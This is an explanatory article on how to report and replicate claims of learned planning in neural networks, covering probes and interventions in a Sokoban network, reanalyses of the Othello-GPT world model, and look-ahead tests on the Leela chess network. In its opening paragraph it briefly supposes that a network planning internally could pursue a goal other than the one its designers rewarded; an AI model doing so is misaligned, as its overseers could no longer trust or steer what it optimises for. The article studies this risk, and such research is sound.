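# Reporting and replication practices that make learned-planning claims checkable

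## What a learned-planning claim asserts and what it takes to check one

Learned planning is computation that a neural network acquires in training and that represents future actions or states and uses them to choose the present action. Many game-playing programs also plan, but their designers wrote the planning procedure by hand. Evidence for learned planning comes mostly from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Researchers train a network, record the numbers it computes while it plays a game or writes a line of text, and report that those numbers contain a plan. They are interested partly because of AI safety. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) points out that a network that plans internally could plan towards a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

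Readers can seldom check such a finding from a paper's text alone. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other about the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists "reproducibility gaps" among its weaknesses. Many of the field's techniques have many settings and require heavy training, their results vary with seemingly irrelevant factors, and authors often say little about whether repeated runs give the same result.

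### World model, plan and search

The weakest claim that people classify as planning is that a network has a world model, an internal representation of the state of its environment. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines the term using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, whose network takes in a camera image and outputs a motor command. The network contains a world model if a simple function, of a kind fixed in advance, turns the numbers it computes partway through into the robot's position on a floor plan.

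In symbols, the world W produces the input X through an observation function α (the camera), the first part of the network f₁ turns X into internal numbers Z, and a simple function g turns Z into the model M. A separate function φ₁ maps the world straight to M, as a person would by looking at the room and marking the plan. The definition requires φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, at least approximately, so the route through the network has to end at the same mark. Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function extracts it from the raw input, and as "emergent" only if no equally simple function extracts it from the output. Because of the first condition, finding the present positions of the boxes inside the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied would show very little, since the network's input is a picture with one colour for each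 kind of tile.

Li and colleagues deliberately exclude from this definition any ability to simulate the results of actions. A vacuum cleaner with a perfect stored floor plan might still follow a fixed rule, such as turning left at every wall. Likewise, the network that researchers trained on the board game Othello might follow a fixed rule, even though the board position can be read from its activations.

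A claim that the network holds a plan goes further. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, one wrong push can make the level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They call it causally represented if a simple model can predict those actions from the network's present internal state with sufficient accuracy, and if changing that state changes the actions in the way the simple model predicts.

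A claim of search is stronger still, because search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating where each would lead, and selecting the one with the highest value. Evidence for search therefore has to include alternative futures and some quantity that ranks them, and a representation of the current board contains neither.

Even good evidence that a network has a plan does not settle whether it searches, as the Sokoban case shows. The researchers found a plan that predicts box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They looked for an internal estimate of how good each plan was but did not find one. They also found no correlation between whether the network benefited from extra computing time on a level and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine there. In one level the network's plan for a box changed partway through, which suggests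 that it considered alternatives one after another, but they saw no sign that it held two plans at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense, though it might be searching with a heuristic they did not think to test.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. The Sokoban network has 192 of them for each square of a ten-by-ten grid. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from activations, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a given square. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations.

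Suppose a square had just two activations, with values 1 and 2, and the probe for "a box will leave upwards" had weights 3 and −1. The weighted sum is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. If the probe predicts an upward push only when the sum is above 5, it predicts none here. To intervene, the researcher raises the sum to a high value, say 11, with the smallest possible change to the activations, which means moving them in proportion to the probe's weights. Adding 3 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second gives 4 and 1, and 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11. The network then continues from the altered activations, and the researcher checks whether the box goes up. Taufeeque and colleagues use the same rule on the full set of activations: h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖², where h is the activations, p is the probe's weights and α (unrelated to the camera function above) is the target value, which governs the steering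 strength. They also set the sums for the other directions to zero.

The second step is necessary because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the activations have two parts, one containing a world model and the other used for all later computation. A probe could recover the world model perfectly, but erasing it would not change the network's behavior.

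This happens in trained networks too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task. A probe for tense still reached 78.4% accuracy on one of these classifiers, compared with 80.4% on a classifier trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors; when the researchers started with random vectors instead, accuracy on another variant dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. These were small language classifiers that did no planning, but the Sokoban study shows the same pattern. Its probe for the next box that the agent would push had an F1 score of 74.2 (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases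 it finds, and 100 is perfect). Interventions with that probe changed the agent's action as intended only 5.5% of the time. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4, and interventions with it worked 49.3% of the time.

A weak probe or a failed intervention is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to infer from poor probing performance that a property is absent, because the probe may be too limited. *Probing Classifiers*, a 2021 review, notes that researchers usually make this inference. Unchanged behaviour after an intervention also doesn't prove that the information was unused, because the network may keep a second copy elsewhere. The Sokoban researchers suspect something similar in their own failed interventions, where they altered one square and left the activations at the other squares contradicting it.

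A more powerful probe, such as one with hidden layers, may compute the answer itself rather than find it in the model's activations. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they give the inputs random labels, train the same probe on those, and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A successful intervention is evidence that the altered activations influence behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn that the change can act through unintended pathways, so it does not by itself explain the mechanism.

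### From a training run to a published number

The 49.3% above depends on a long series of choices. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of 1.29 million parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards good play, on 900,000 levels for about two billion steps. They repeated the training from five random seeds, which fix the starting weights and other chance events, and picked one of the resulting networks for the main analysis. All the later results depend on that network's saved weights, called the checkpoint.

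They then ran that network on about 3,400 hard levels and recorded its activations, leaving out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. They labeled each square with the direction in which a box later moved off it in the network's own play, or with "none" if no box did. This labeling scheme is fairly natural, but the choice is less so in Othello, where squares can be labeled as black, white or empty, or as mine, theirs or empty. A linear probe may do well with one scheme and badly with the other.

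The Sokoban probe was validated on a held-out 20% of the timesteps. Consecutive timesteps in a game look much alike, so splitting by timestep can put near-copies of training positions in the validation set and inflate the probe's score. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, class this kind of dependence between training and test data as data leakage. Whether it affected the Sokoban score depends on how the 20% was chosen, which outsiders can't check without the split itself.

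The probe was linear, with a penalty on large weights. The researchers tried a range of learning rates and penalties and kept the best on the held-out data. They gave the probe all three layers of the network together, though another team might have used only one. For the intervention, they tried a range of target values and settled on 30 for box directions and 10 for the agent's own direction, because a value that is too low has no effect and one that is too high makes the agent move at random. Trying many settings and keeping the best can make the final figure look better than it should.

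Even with the network, probe and target value fixed, the score depends on how success is defined. The 49.3% is an average over 24,000 data points. It rises to 82.5% if success means only that the intervention can send the box in any one of the alternative directions without an obvious dead end. The results also depended on the intervention's formula. A simpler intervention, which adds the probe's weights once, had worked for another team on small handcrafted levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues report needing the adaptive version to see effects on hard levels.

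### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

Reproduction reruns the original procedure on the original materials to check whether it gives the same numbers. Reanalysis applies a different analysis to the original materials, for example by using a new probe on the same saved network. Replication tests the same claim with new materials, such as a retrained network or a different one.

Other writers use these words differently, sometimes in opposite senses. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions from six contexts and finds them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match other sciences, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), so an older computing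 paper may mean by one word what a newer paper means by the other. Under the ACM's current definitions, given in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), a different team reproduces a result with the same experimental setup and replicates it with a different one. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) includes a definition by Drummond in which reproducibility requires changes and replicability avoids them. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), which came out of a programme at the NeurIPS conference, comes closest to the senses above. It uses "reproducible" for the same data and the same analysis, and "robust" for the same data under a different analysis, which is roughly a reanalysis.

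For a claim about what a network has learned, retraining with a new seed is replication, even with the original training code and levels. The claim is about the trained network, and a new seed produces a different one. Many machine learning researchers would call this a reproduction, because the setup is almost unchanged.

Semmelrock and colleagues distinguish getting the same outcome from reaching the same interpretation. A reproduction should give the published score or something very close to it. Two separately trained networks will hardly ever give identical scores, so researchers should instead compare whether the plan is present and affects the actions. A successful reproduction is only modest evidence, since rerunning code that contains an error repeats the error.

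How much of a claim an outsider can check depends on what the original team has released. Semmelrock and colleagues adopt a scheme by Gundersen with four tiers: a written description alone, description with code, description with data, and all three together. Learned-planning claims need a finer division, because "code" covers training, probing and intervening, and "data" covers both the environment levels and the labelled activations.

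| Item released | Check it permits | What stays impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | An attempt at replication from scratch | Knowing what the original team did |
| Trained weights | Reanalysis of the same network with new probes and interventions | Any direct test of a claim about that particular network |
| Training code, settings and seeds | Replication by retraining under the original conditions | Finding out whether a second run under those conditions would learn the same thing |
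| Checkpoints from during training | Reanalysis of when the representation appeared | Dating its appearance in the original run |
| Probe inputs and labels | Reanalysis with other probes or label schemes; calculation of a floor, the score that simple features of the input reach without the activations | Telling a disagreement about the network from a disagreement about the labels |
| Train/test split | Reproduction of the score on the same examples; a search for leakage | Ruling out near-copies on both sides |
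| Probe code, probe weights and choice of layer | Reproduction of the probe's score; use of the same probe on new inputs | Knowing whether a different score comes from a different probe |
| Intervention code and steering strength | Reproduction of the causal effect | Interpreting a failed attempt, which may reflect only a push of the wrong size |
| List of settings tried and tests that failed | An estimate of how far selection raised the published figure | That estimate, even with all the code behind the final figure |

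One released item rarely makes up for the lack of another. With the weights but no training code, outsiders can run new probes on the network but cannot check whether a second training run would learn the same thing. If they have only the training code, they can train a similar network, but if the plan is missing from it, they cannot tell whether the original finding was wrong or the two networks differ. Training checkpoints are useful mainly for studying how a representation forms. Barez and colleagues credit public model suites such as Pythia, which include intermediate checkpoints and a public training corpus, with making such work possible to do systematically.

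## Three analyses of the released Othello network

In 2022, researchers trained a small language model to continue games of Othello and published its weights, the games and the code. They concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form. Other researchers have since reanalyzed the same weights. One study found that a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly after the squares were relabeled. A later one measured how much of the probes' accuracy a program could reach without looking inside the network.

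### The network and its training

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence memorises statistical regularities or builds a model of the process that produces the sequence. Li and co-authors Viégas and Wattenberg later wrote the definition of a world model that uses the robot vacuum cleaner.

Researchers can compute the exact state of an Othello board from the moves played. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the board from a list of moves requires tracking every flip.

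The network has eight layers and computes 512 activations per move at each layer. Its input is the list of squares played so far, written as 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square outside the centre four. Nothing in the input shows that the squares form a grid or that discs flip. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another version on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games. On sequences it had never seen, that version made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time. They also trained a network on championship games, but the later reanalyses and all the figures below concern the one trained on random games.

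The results are evidence for a world model and not for planning. Random games contain no strategy for a network to learn, and predicting which moves are legal now doesn't require looking ahead. The probes in all three analyses target the current position or the discs that the latest move flipped. Nobody looked for a future move or board, or claimed to have found a plan. The case matters for planning claims because researchers also use probes and interventions to support those, and here outsiders had the materials to check the results.

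### Probes for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty from the activations at a single layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time, and their best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time. That is not much better than the 26.7% error of the best linear probe on a copy of the network with random weights. They attribute the random network's fairly low error to some information about which moves were played surviving even random processing.

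They then tried a probe with one hidden layer, which can combine activations nonlinearly, and the error fell to 1.7%. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe was still wrong at least 25.4% of the time, so it could not accurately recover the board from the information that random processing preserves. This is good evidence that training put information about the board into the activations.

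The researchers reran the probing experiment 100 times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the error never exceeded 0.10 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between error rates of 20.4% and 1.7%. But every run used the labels black, white and empty, so the repetition could not reveal that different labels would give a different result.

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, the researchers edited that representation. They picked one square, decided what it should contain instead, and changed the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched. Each step follows the rule x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x, where x is the activations, L is the probe's error measured against the edited board, and α is the step size. This is gradient descent, as in training a probe, but it updates the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed. Editing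 one layer would probably not be enough, because later layers also use information about the earlier moves, which still fits the old board. The researchers therefore started at a middle layer and repeated the edit at every layer after it.

They scored the result by counting mistakes in the predicted moves. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test positions, the average was 2.68 mistakes without the intervention, because the predictions still fitted the original board, and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards are the more convincing test because the network cannot have learned responses to them from its training games.

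The linear probes failed, the nonlinear ones were accurate, and the edits succeeded, so Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Probes for mine, theirs and empty

This conclusion surprised Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who expected networks to store the features they use as directions in their activations, which can be recovered with a weighted sum. He also distrusted editing activations by gradient descent through a nonlinear probe, because such a powerful method can push a network far from its normal operation. The evidence was also consistent with the network storing simpler features linearly and the nonlinear probe computing the colours from them.

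In March 2023 he described his test of this idea in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one so that a particular square was no longer a legal next move. He then ran the network on both versions and copied the values of single neurons from the original run into the altered run to see which ones restored the original prediction. One neuron in a middle layer recovered about 75% of the difference on its own. When he looked at the positions where this neuron was most active, he found that it responded to two neighbouring squares with discs of opposite colours. Which colour had to be where depended on whose turn it was, because one square always had to hold the opponent's disc and the other the disc of the player to move.

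Nanda guessed from this that the network does not track black and white. He trained one linear probe on odd-numbered moves, when black plays, and another on even-numbered moves, when white plays. Both were almost perfectly accurate. The odd-move probe also worked fairly well on even moves if he swapped its black and white answers, and the two probes were nearly negatives of each other.

He spent about 20 hours on this work before a much longer write-up, and he was open about its limits. He left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaves oddly, and games in which a player had to pass. He acknowledged that his probes probably had a somewhat easier task than the original ones. He measured accuracy on only 100 games. He tried his interventions on a handful of examples, sometimes had to adjust the steering strength, and called the interventions the weakest part of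 the investigation.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) followed with a more systematic version in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used a single linear probe per layer for all moves and labelled each square as mine, theirs or empty from the point of view of the player to move. On 1,000 games kept out of training, the best linear probe was correct 99.6% of the time with these labels and 75.0% of the time with the original labels of black, white and empty, on the same network weights. A nonlinear probe with the original labels reached 98.7%.

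For the 2022 result, Li and colleagues split their probe data at random by position, not by game, which risks the same data leakage as splitting Sokoban play by timestep. The last figure above shows that a probe of the same type does just as well on entirely separate games, so leakage cannot account for their probe's accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues compared their probe with two simple baselines. The first doesn't use the network. It predicts the most common state for each square at that point in the game, based on 60,000 games, and scores 61.8%. The second is a linear probe on a randomly initialised network, and scores between 34% and 37%.

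The random-network score is hard to reconcile with the earlier work, in which linear probes on an untrained network were right about 71% to 73% of the time. It is also lower than the score for always answering "empty", which should be about 46% because the number of empty squares falls steadily from 60 to none over a game. This baseline must have been trained or scored differently, but the paper does not explain how. The 99.6% doesn't depend on it, since the relevant comparisons are with the 61.8% and the other probes on the trained network. But a reader who trusted this baseline would think that training contributes far more than the 2022 figures suggest.

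### Why the original labels defeat a linear probe

Suppose the network linearly stores whose turn it is and whether the disc on a given square belongs to the player to move. Let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 when the disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "theirs". An occupied square then has four cases.

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | p | m | p × m | Disc colour |
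|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move (mine) | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent (theirs) | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Player to move (mine) | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent (theirs) | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

The disc is white when exactly one of the statements "black is to move" and "the disc is mine" is true. This relation is an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. A linear probe would need weights a and b and a constant c such that ap + bm + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones, where p is 1 if black is to move and −1 otherwise, and m is 1 if the disc is mine and −1 otherwise. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0, which contradicts the first result.

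A probe for mine and theirs doesn't have this difficulty, because the value it predicts is m itself. A probe for black and white also avoids it when restricted to odd-numbered moves, where p is always +1 and colour is therefore the same as ownership. This is why the separate probes in Nanda's post worked.

Adding a hidden layer to the probe also removes the problem. Two hidden units are enough, one computing max(0, p + m) and the other max(0, −p − m). Their sum is 2 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones. A nonlinear probe can therefore recover disc colour almost perfectly from a network that stores only turn and ownership, because the probe combines the two itself.

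If this account is right, a linear probe with the original labels should recognise empty squares and do little better than chance on the rest. About 46% of squares are empty on average, so the probe should score roughly 73%, which is the 46% plus half of the remaining 54%. Nanda and colleagues measured 75.0%. They also found that a linear probe can tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first step that combines information across moves.

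Nanda presented the exclusive-or as speculation about what the original nonlinear probe had learned. He considered examining the inner workings of one of the released nonlinear probes, which would have tested the idea directly, but it looked like too much trouble. The indirect evidence is still good. The odd-move and even-move probes are nearly negatives of each other, as the account predicts. The later paper also found, without relying on board probes, that some components in the network attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

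Whether the original conclusion was wrong depends partly on definitions. Disc colour is a nonlinear function of the activations, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the 2022 paper. They give the example of a network that stores the square of a distance, where a researcher looking for the distance would find a nonlinear representation and one looking for its square would find a linear one. But "essential" was too strong a word for a nonlinearity that disappears when the researcher changes the labels. They conclude that describing the discs as black and white was a preconception, though it seemed sensible to people watching the board.

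### Editing the board with simple addition

If the network uses "mine" and "theirs" as directions, changing a disc's owner should not require gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations at each layer, and otherwise followed the original test. Without an intervention, the predictions contained 2.723 mistakes on average. The original nonlinear method reduced this to 0.12, and simple addition to 0.10.

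The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to matter much, so a far cruder method does equally well. This matters because gradient descent can search for any change that makes the probe give the desired answer, including changes unrelated to how the network normally stores the board. Adding a fixed direction leaves much less room for that. The researchers also tried emptying an occupied square, which Li and colleagues had not done. Addition left 0.02 mistakes in this test, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method and 2.73 with no intervention. The edit must cover enough layers to work, possibly because the network still has information about the original board from the layers it missed.

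The same paper found a limit to the claim that the network chooses its predictions using its internal representation of the board. If it always did so, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct list of legal moves. The researchers compared the earliest layer at which the linear probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the network's own output step, applied to that layer, gave exactly the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes appeared before the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on.

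The network might not need every square to find the legal moves, so two more versions of the check used easier requirements. One required 90% of the squares, and the other required only the squares that make each move legal. The moves still came first in some late positions, probably because most empty squares on a nearly full board are playable, so a shortcut based on emptiness and a few neighbours may be enough.

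Editing the board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.112 mistakes compared with 1.988 without intervention. The authors suggest that the network has several ways to reach an answer and that the board is only one of them late in the game. The timing evidence is weaker than the editing evidence because it depends on when a probe can read the board. The probe becomes less accurate towards the end of games, so if the network held the board in a slightly different form there, the board would seem to appear late or not at all.

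### A floor for the probe scores

An accuracy of 75% on a three-way choice means little unless we know what accuracy is possible without the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, preprint, October 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score a predictor can reach from a stated set of simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the score it could reach from the full input.

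For a numerical target T, simple features O and full input I, Garg defines them as

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is how much the target varies overall, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much of that variation remains, on average, for someone who knows the simple features. If they determine the target completely, nothing remains and the floor is 1. If they are useless, the floor is 0. For a target made of categories, such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead. The gap between the two reference points is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that a probe recovers:

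normalised score = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A normalised score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple features, and 1 means that it extracts everything the input contains. A negative score means that the probe does worse than the simple features.

The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on which features count as simple. Garg tried three sets of features, each adding to the previous one.

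| Features available to the floor | Floor, black/white/empty | Floor, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also whether one of the last four moves was on the square, and by whom; distance to the latest move | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The full set shows the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. A program with this information can identify all the empty squares. On occupied squares, Garg's predictor gets the colour right 64% of the time, because many discs have kept or returned to their original colour. The 0.62 in the top row also agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues obtained by guessing the most common state, which uses the same information.

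Garg then trained new probes on the released checkpoint. With the original labels, the linear probe scored 0.745, below the floor of 0.80. Its normalised score is (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ −0.28, or −0.30 from Garg's unrounded figures. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the linear probe scored 0.986 against a floor of 0.81, which gives (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93, or 0.92 from the unrounded figures. A probe that recovers 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score must get information about flips from the activations, because the features used to calculate the floor contain none.

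Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function can extract it from the raw input. With the relative labels, the best linear predictor from Garg's simple features reaches 0.80, and the linear probe on the activations scores far higher. With the original labels, the predictor reaches 0.76 and the probe 0.745, so the linear probe offers no evidence that the network has computed anything.

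Garg's nonlinear probe with the original labels scored 0.892, or 45% of the available gap, though Garg notes that disc placement alone would account for much of that accuracy. The data came from eight positions in each of 1,000 new games. Setting games aside for selection and testing left about 4,700 positions per square for training, whereas Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games available. Garg points out that the smaller dataset makes these probe accuracies, and therefore the normalised scores, lower bounds.

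Replacing 0.892 in the formula with the 98.7% that Nanda and colleagues measured raises the normalised score from 0.45 to about 0.93. More training data might also raise the floor, so the true figure could be somewhat lower, but the 0.45 probably reflects the small training set much more than any weakness in the 2022 result. The linear probe's negative score calls for the same caution, because Li and colleagues had reported 79.6% for theirs, which is level with the floor. On all three measurements, though, the linear probe with the original labels shows little or nothing beyond disc placement.

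| Accuracy | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Linear probe, mine/theirs/empty | Not reported | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Best linear probe on an untrained network, black/white/empty for Li and colleagues | 73.3% | 37% | Not reported |
| Guess from square and move number | Not reported | 61.8% | 62% |

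The choice of simple features is also open to dispute. A predictor that estimated flips by some rough rule would raise the floor and lower every normalised score, and the method sets no limit on how sophisticated the features can be. Garg recommends that researchers fix the features before looking at the probe scores and, where there is no obvious choice, report several sets, as in the Othello analysis. A floor cannot show whether the network uses what the probe finds, so it can only complement interventions. The preprint has a single author, who used AI coding agents to help write and debug the analysis code and says he checked their output.

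Garg could apply the same test to published claims about much larger models, because a floor can be calculated without the network. Earlier researchers had reported that probes on two versions of the language model Llama-2 could predict the coordinates of places in New York City, with R² scores (the share of variation explained) of 0.22 and 0.36. A predictor that used only the spelling of the place names scored 0.33. Names often include a borough or a street number, so these probe scores are weak evidence that the models have a map of the city.

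### What the release allowed

Nanda thanks Kenneth Li for making the weights, dataset and code public, and says the project would not have been possible without them. The later paper similarly thanks the original authors. Nanda needed the weights to find the neuron that responded to "mine" and "theirs", because he had to run the network on altered games and copy values between runs. The dataset and code saved him from rebuilding the setup, and the published intervention test allowed a direct comparison between simple addition and the original method. He also released his own code and a notebook.

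Nanda worked on the original weights, so the linear result can't be due to a second network having learned a different representation. Because the checkpoint was public, Garg could also test it before probing it. On new random games, the network's top prediction was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions. The error rate of about 0.06% is higher than the published 0.01% but still very small, and some of the errors occur after a pass, which the input doesn't mark.

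The central original claim, that the network has a representation of the board, has held up best, and the simpler probes and edits have strengthened the case for it since 2022. The claim that the representation affects the predicted moves has also held up, although the network seems to have other ways of finding legal moves late in the game. The claim that the representation has no simple linear form has not held up.

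Nanda reports some evidence that the linear answer was not obvious beforehand, though it may seem so now because the network has to predict moves for both sides and the rules treat them alike. He learned of a separate discussion between Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper. As he understands it, Olah had recorded a prediction beforehand that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the network's representation was truly nonlinear. Nanda's brief account is second-hand and gives neither the date nor the wording of the predictions, so it is weaker evidence than a public registration would be. It does suggest that well-informed people disagreed before the result came in and that the experiment could have gone either way. Wattenberg later co-wrote the paper reporting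 the linear representation with Nanda and Lee.

This agreement concerns only one set of weights. To investigate whether other networks learn the same representation, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*.

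## Follow-up studies on a shared chess network

Outside researchers have been able to test a claim about planning in a chess network, much as the Othello reanalyses tested a claim about a world model. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported that the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move. They released the network, their puzzles and their code. Two follow-up studies used the same network to examine longer lines of play and puzzles that the network gets wrong.

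### The network and the test positions

The chess engine Leela combines a neural network with a hand-written search program that plays out possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, so any look-ahead they found had to come from training. The network takes the current position as input. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares.

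The original network also takes in the previous seven positions. The researchers wanted to make small changes to a position and would have had to invent a matching history each time. Leaving the history out usually made little difference but sometimes changed the output a lot, for reasons they could not identify. So they finetuned the network (trained it a little further) until it behaved the same with or without a history. The finetuned version plays as well as the original. The evidence that it also works the same way internally is only anecdotal. Some components they had already interpreted still seemed to do the same job.

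The test positions are puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line for both sides. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next turn. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move to h4 while still choosing the knight move.

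They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500, or 2.5%. To remove easy ones, they used a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters and discarded any puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's moves in the best line. They also discarded puzzles in which the main network gave any of the player's moves less than 50%. Finally, they required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move would be unpredictable if the opponent had a real choice. They set these thresholds after looking at a few puzzles by hand, and they say they did not tune the thresholds on any interpretability result.

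The filter limits the claim to hard, forcing puzzles that this network solves, and Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim look-ahead in every position. The filter also raised the share of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. This happens mostly because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. Most of the effects they report are stronger in these same-square puzzles, so an average over the filtered set overstates the effects in the other puzzles.

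The small network's failure on a puzzle also doesn't prove that the puzzle needs look-ahead, because the main network has about 280 times as many parameters and can also store many more patterns.

Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that the network solved. In the preprint, they gave the questionable reason that a network can't be expected to represent the best line in a puzzle it fails. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they gave the more modest reason that when the network fails, researchers don't know which of many wrong lines to look for.

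### Three tests for a future move

The first test was activation patching, which copies values from one run of a network into another. Nanda had also used it on the Othello network. For each puzzle, the researchers made a "corrupted" version by adding or removing a pawn or moving one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. From a few hundred candidates in a typical position, they chose one that cut the main network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but changed the small network's output as little as possible. They hoped this would avoid changes that spoil the move for obvious reasons. They then ran the main network on the original puzzle and, at one layer, replaced one square's activations with those from the corrupted version.

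They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. If p starts at 50%, the log odds are 0, and a reduction of 1.88 leaves odds of e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.15, or a probability of 13%. For comparison, they found the most damaging square in each puzzle, excluding the landing squares of the first and third moves and the corrupted square. Patching it reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it picks the worst of 61 squares after seeing the results.

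Next they looked at attention heads, the components that copy information between squares. Each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights, and each entry sets how much information one square receives from another. Of the network's 360 heads, L12H12, in layer 12, had the largest effect when patched. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest entry was the one carrying information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that entry to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together.

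They also found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. If a rook makes the third move, the "rook heads" might help compute what it would do from its new square. When the researchers blocked the heads for the piece that made the third move from carrying information out of that square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

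Their third test was a probe that gives each square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

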